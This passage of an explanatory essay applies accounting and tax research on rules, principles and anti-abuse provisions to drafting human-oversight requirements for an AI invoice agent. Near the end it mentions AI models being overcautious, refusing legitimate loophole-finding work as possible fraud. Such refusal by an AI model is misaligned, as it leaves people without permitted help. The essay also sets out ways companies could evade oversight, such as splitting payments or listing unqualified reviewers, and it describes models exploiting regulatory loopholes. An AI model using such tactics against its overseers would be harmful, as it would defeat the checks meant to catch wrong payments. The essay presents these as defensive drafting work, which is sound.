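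Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers. In a test on one lease, 49 participants applied the 75 per cent line and 47 applied the general phrase. Of the 47, 85 per cent recorded the lease as debt, a much larger share than among the 49. This group was also more likely to agree with each other, despite the phrase's vaguer wording. A strong audit committee (the directors who supervise a company's accounts) made officers less aggressive in their reporting under the 75 per cent line but had no effect under the general phrase.

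*Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a later experiment by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, complicates this. In it, 135 experienced preparers of accounts in the United States and Bangladesh classified a similar lease. Each played the controller of a company that would narrowly miss its earnings forecast unless the lease stayed off the balance sheet. Half were told that executives received shares they could sell at any time, and the rest that executives had to hold their shares for at least five years. Participants rated the lease from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease), so a lower average means more aggressive reporting.

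| Wording | Executives can sell their shares at any time | Executives must hold their shares for five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent line | 5.60 | 6.39 |
| "The major part" | 6.93 | 5.09 |

The fixed line led to more aggressive reporting under short-term pay, as Agoglia and colleagues had found, but the general phrase did so under long-term pay. The reversal is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but neither gap is convincing by itself. Judging by the published averages and spreads, if the wording made no difference, gaps this large would still arise about 9% of the time under short-term pay and 15% under long-term pay. Over both kinds of pay, the two wordings gave almost the same average, 5.99 and 6.05.

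Hunter and colleagues expected people with long-term incentives to worry less about justifying themselves to regulators, and so to feel freer to use the flexibility of a general phrase. But they found no sign in participants' answers to follow-up questions that fear of regulators explained the results in any group. Agoglia and colleagues did find that this fear partly explained their results. It is therefore unclear whether a general standard works only when people expect somebody to check.

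The fixed line in the experiment still required judgement, because participants had to decide whether to count an optional eighth year on a seven-year lease. A fixed figure therefore leaves room for interpretation unless the drafter defines what counts towards it. Participants also read "the major part" in very different ways. Those who applied the phrase thought on average that it began at about 63 per cent, and only 26 of the 67 put it between 70 and 80 per cent. Many of them read the vague wording as stricter than the American line.

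Hunter and colleagues also describe an experiment by Peytcheva (2018), who paid people more for classifying a picture as a rabbit than as a duck. When the picture was fairly clear, rules and principles gave the same results. When it was more ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer under principles than under rules. But Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* describes a mathematical model by Gao, Sapra and Xue that favours rules when evidence is weak, because managers could otherwise manipulate the evidence. Both results may be right, since weak evidence is not quite the same as an ambiguous picture, but they leave a drafter without a simple way to choose between rules and principles in hard cases.

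Studies of real accounts are just as divided. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins and colleagues, 2012) compared matched companies from the Fortune Global 500 between 2007 and 2009. Ten of the 32 companies under American rules recorded no leases as debt, compared with four of the 32 under international standards. *The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) studied retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, including periods when some of these countries changed standards. It found that neither requiring companies to apply a principle nor leaving out fixed lines materially increased the use of capital leases.

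Some apparent avoidance may also have another explanation. Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel found that companies chose operating leases mainly for reasons of business strategy, according to UCLA Anderson Review. American bankruptcy law, for example, treats an operating lease as a rental, so the owner may recover the asset without long court proceedings. Similarly, an assessor who finds many invoices just under €5,000 should check whether a supplier sells a machine for €4,990.

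The wording of a requirement may affect how companies avoid it more than whether they do. *The impact of principles based vs rules based accounting standard* links principles to a lower probability of financial misconduct but to more earnings management through accounting estimates. It links rules to earnings management through changes to the business itself, which can cost more. For instance, a company that wants to report a higher profit might revise its estimate of unpaid bills under principles, but cut research under rules. Similarly, an invoice company would argue about the meaning of "effective" under a standard, but split its payments under a list, which would at least leave a trace in the log.

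The evidence somewhat supports the view that people avoid fixed lines more when they benefit from it quickly. The support is weaker than it would be from the 2011 experiments alone, and all of it comes from accounting. A finance manager with a yearly bonus for low staff costs is closer to the short-term condition, so a drafter should be especially careful about relying on a bare list in that case. Changing the bonus might reduce avoidance more than rewording the requirement would.

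### Anti-abuse provisions

American tax law relies on anti-abuse provisions that let the government tax a transaction according to its substance rather than its form. For example, a company can return money to its shareholders by paying a dividend or buying back some of their shares. If the tax on a buyback is lower, the government may argue that a particular buyback was really a dividend.

The legal scholar David Weisbach defended vague anti-abuse provisions in a 1999 article, *Formalism in the Tax Law*. In a comment on the article, *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, Levmore (1999) sums up its central argument as the danger that "the uncommon will become common". A rule that overlooks a rare transaction does little harm if the transaction stays rare. But taxpayers can see the rule before they act, so many will switch to the transaction it overlooked.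 A drafter who relies on rules alone must therefore cover even very unusual cases, which makes the rules long. Adding a vague anti-abuse provision allows the rules to stay simpler.

This can happen quickly with the invoice agent. Before anyone writes a clause about payments above €5,000, perhaps one large invoice in 1,000 arrives in two parts, and a drafter could reasonably ignore split invoices. Once approval depends on payment size, the purchasing department could have every large invoice split.

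Anti-abuse provisions in tax law usually favour the tax authority. A company that pays a dividend can't normally claim later that it was really a buyback. Levmore sees nothing suspicious in this, and compares it with an airline that gives away the seats of passengers who reach the gate less than 15 minutes before departure but owes them nothing if the plane is late. He argues that most taxpayers would not value a right to argue substance over form enough to pay the higher tax rates it would require. One-way treatment also seems fair in AI oversight, since the company chooses its own arrangement and knows more about it than the assessor does.

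An anti-abuse provision for the invoice agent might read:

> If the company splits, renames, reroutes or reschedules payments, or changes who counts as a reviewer, so that a listed clause no longer applies, the assessor may apply the clause as if the change had not happened, but must first show that wrong payments are at least as likely to become final as under the arrangement the clause forbids. The company then has 30 days to correct the arrangement before any other consequence follows. The company may also describe a planned change to the assessor. If the assessor accepts the change in writing, that decision stands until the next assessment, provided the description was accurate.

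This provision applies whatever the company's reason for the change, because an assessor can't inspect a motive. Unlike this provision, the residual clause covers unlisted failures even if nobody has changed anything.

The main objection is that a company can check its rota against a clause on duty hours, but can't be sure how an assessor will judge the substance of a change. Levmore gives the example of a driver who faces a huge penalty at 56 miles per hour and none at 55. If the driver doesn't trust the speedometer, 45 may seem safer. Similarly, the invoice company might send every payment to its reviewer to avoid being accused of splitting, and tire the reviewer out.

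Levmore's example also suggests an answer. If the driver at 56 paid only for the extra harm of going one mile per hour faster, he would have little reason to slow down to 45. The 30-day correction period has a similar effect because a company that guesses wrongly doesn't immediately lose its agent. Advance approval covers the planned changes that worry the company most, although answering the questions takes the assessor time. These measures reduce the uncertainty without removing it, and a company with only a few low-risk agents may reasonably rely on its general standard instead.

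Levmore also proposes "double blind" rules, where the government fixes a limit in advance but reveals it only afterwards. For instance, it could announce that a lower tax rate applies to assets held for more than some period between three months and five years, and publish the exact period after the tax year ends. Taxpayers could not plan around the exact limit, and the government could not change it after seeing what they had done. Anyone who held an asset for five years would still be sure of the lower rate.

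An assessor could do this with the planted-error test by drawing the pass mark at random from 6 to 12 and sealing it in an envelope. A company that had cut its review until it stopped only 45 per cent of wrong payments would then pass about 56 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent. One that stopped 80 per cent would still almost certainly pass. But a company that stopped exactly half would fail nearly one time in three, although the original test was meant to reject only companies below half. A hidden pass mark is therefore better for deciding who needs a closer look than for disqualifying anyone.

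### Testing a draft

The drafter can find many loopholes before a company does, by asking people to look for them:

1. Give the testers the complete draft and a description of the agent. Ask each to design an arrangement that passes every clause, is plainly bad, and costs less than proper oversight. The last condition matters because companies usually avoid requirements to save money or time.
2. Have somebody else apply the clauses literally, to check that the arrangement really passes.
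3. Ask the tester to describe one harmful action that would get through. If nobody can describe one, the arrangement may be unusual but sound.
4. Choose a repair, then apply the amended draft to several sound arrangements to make sure that it doesn't forbid them.
5. Repeat with new testers until a round produces nothing worth repairing.

Employees who work with the agent are good testers because they know which shortcuts would save them trouble. But they have a reason to keep the best loophole to themselves, so the company could pay a small reward for each one they report that leads to an amendment.

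The right repair depends on the kind of gap. If an assessor can recognise the gap from a single fact, a new clause or a better definition in an existing one is suitable. If the gap is one of many variations that the drafter could not list, a wider residual clause is better. The general standard should cover matters of degree and gaps that no clause could close without forbidding sound arrangements. The table applies this to the invoice agent, assuming that each company still stops at least six of the 20 planted errors.

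| Arrangement that passes | What gets through | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the night guard a login and lists the guard as a reviewer. | A false invoice at midnight, which the guard has no idea how to check | Define a reviewer as someone who has caught at least half of the errors in a recent test. |
| The agent pays large invoices at night in parts of €20. | A €9,000 payment to a fraudster | Add a clause that limits exempt payments to €200 a night. |
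| Reviewers see invoices in a language they can't read. | A bill for goods that nobody ordered | Widen the residual clause from "seen the details" to "seen and understood the details". |
| The company cuts reviewers' hours until they stop 45 per cent of wrong payments. | More than half of all wrong payments | Rely on the general standard, because a higher pass mark would reject some acceptable reviewers by chance. |

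The drafter can also ask an AI model to look for loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model is good at this. The model receives the pre-amendment text of a real regulation, in a field such as securities law, immigration, tax or healthcare billing, and looks for strategies that comply with the wording but give an outsized benefit. A second model judges whether each strategy uses the loophole that the amendment later closed, and people then check those judgements without using AI.

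The people compare loopholes by how they work, regardless of wording. For example, American executives can arrange share sales in advance under a trading plan. One strategy is to set up a plan just before an earnings announcement to lock in sales. This counts as the same loophole as the one addressed by an amendment that forbids starting a plan while holding important information that is not public.

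A company with an older oversight requirement can run the same check. Suppose it has amended its list ten times after incidents. It can give the model the original list and count how many of the ten gaps the model finds. If the model finds eight, its failure to find any gaps in a new draft is fairly reassuring, but if it finds only two, that failure means little. A company's private documents may be a fairer test than published laws, because famous loopholes may appear in the model's training data.

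A model may also find nothing because it is reluctant to answer. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) used only scenarios without major risks. Developers train models to be careful with medical questions, for instance, so including them might have skewed the results. A model asked to design bad oversight of payments might similarly treat the request as possible fraud. The drafter should explain that the purpose is to repair the draft, and plant one obvious gap to see whether the model reports it. People still have to judge whether each arrangement is plainly bad, since a model can easily produce 50 that no company would try.

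### Revising the list

Lease accounting shows how long a known loophole can last. According to Hunter and colleagues, Imhoff and Thomas documented in 1988 that companies which had relied on capital leases moved to operating leases after an American standard put capital leases on the balance sheet. In 2003, SEC staff recommended avoiding percentage tests because "financial engineers" could comply with them while evading their intent. Accounting and Business (2016) reported that the 75 per cent line lasted until 2016, when new American and international standards required companies to put assets and liabilities from all leases on the balance sheet. Even then, the American standard left out leases whose payments vary with use, such as some airport and shop leases, so companies still had a way around the rule.

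An oversight requirement should therefore state which events reopen the list. It can't reopen after every mistake. If 100 of the agent's 100,000 yearly payments are wrong and the company stops 80 per cent of them, 20 will still become final each year. Better triggers would be:

- a single loss above €5,000, or three similar losses in three months, when the arrangement showed none of the listed failures;
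- a wrong payment that the company escaped only by luck, for example because an honest supplier returned the money;
- a rejection under the general standard, the residual clause or the anti-abuse provision, if the same problem could occur elsewhere;
- a clause that rejected an arrangement which later proved sound;
- a new tool, permission or type of task for the agent.

The fourth trigger is easy to neglect because an unnecessary rejection causes no visible accident. Without this trigger, the list would only grow, and companies would spend more and more time on clauses that prevent nothing.

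Whoever revises the list should apply a new clause only to what happens after its publication. Levmore warns that people may become too cautious if they fear retroactive rules. A company could get 30 days to comply, or less if the failure is dangerous enough to justify stopping the agent at once.

Some clauses also need an expiry date, because an agent can change without any incident revealing it. Suppose the supplier updates the agent monthly and each update has a 5 per cent chance of making a particular clause useless. The chance that the clause still works is 74 per cent after six months and 54 per cent after a year. Clauses about what the approval screen shows or how many minutes a check takes might therefore expire after six months. A clause that depends on the bank's recall deadline can last until the bank changes it.

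The clause should stay in force after its expiry date, and the agent should pay no more than €10,000 a day until somebody has reviewed the wording. If expiry removed the clause, the company would gain by missing the meeting to renew it.
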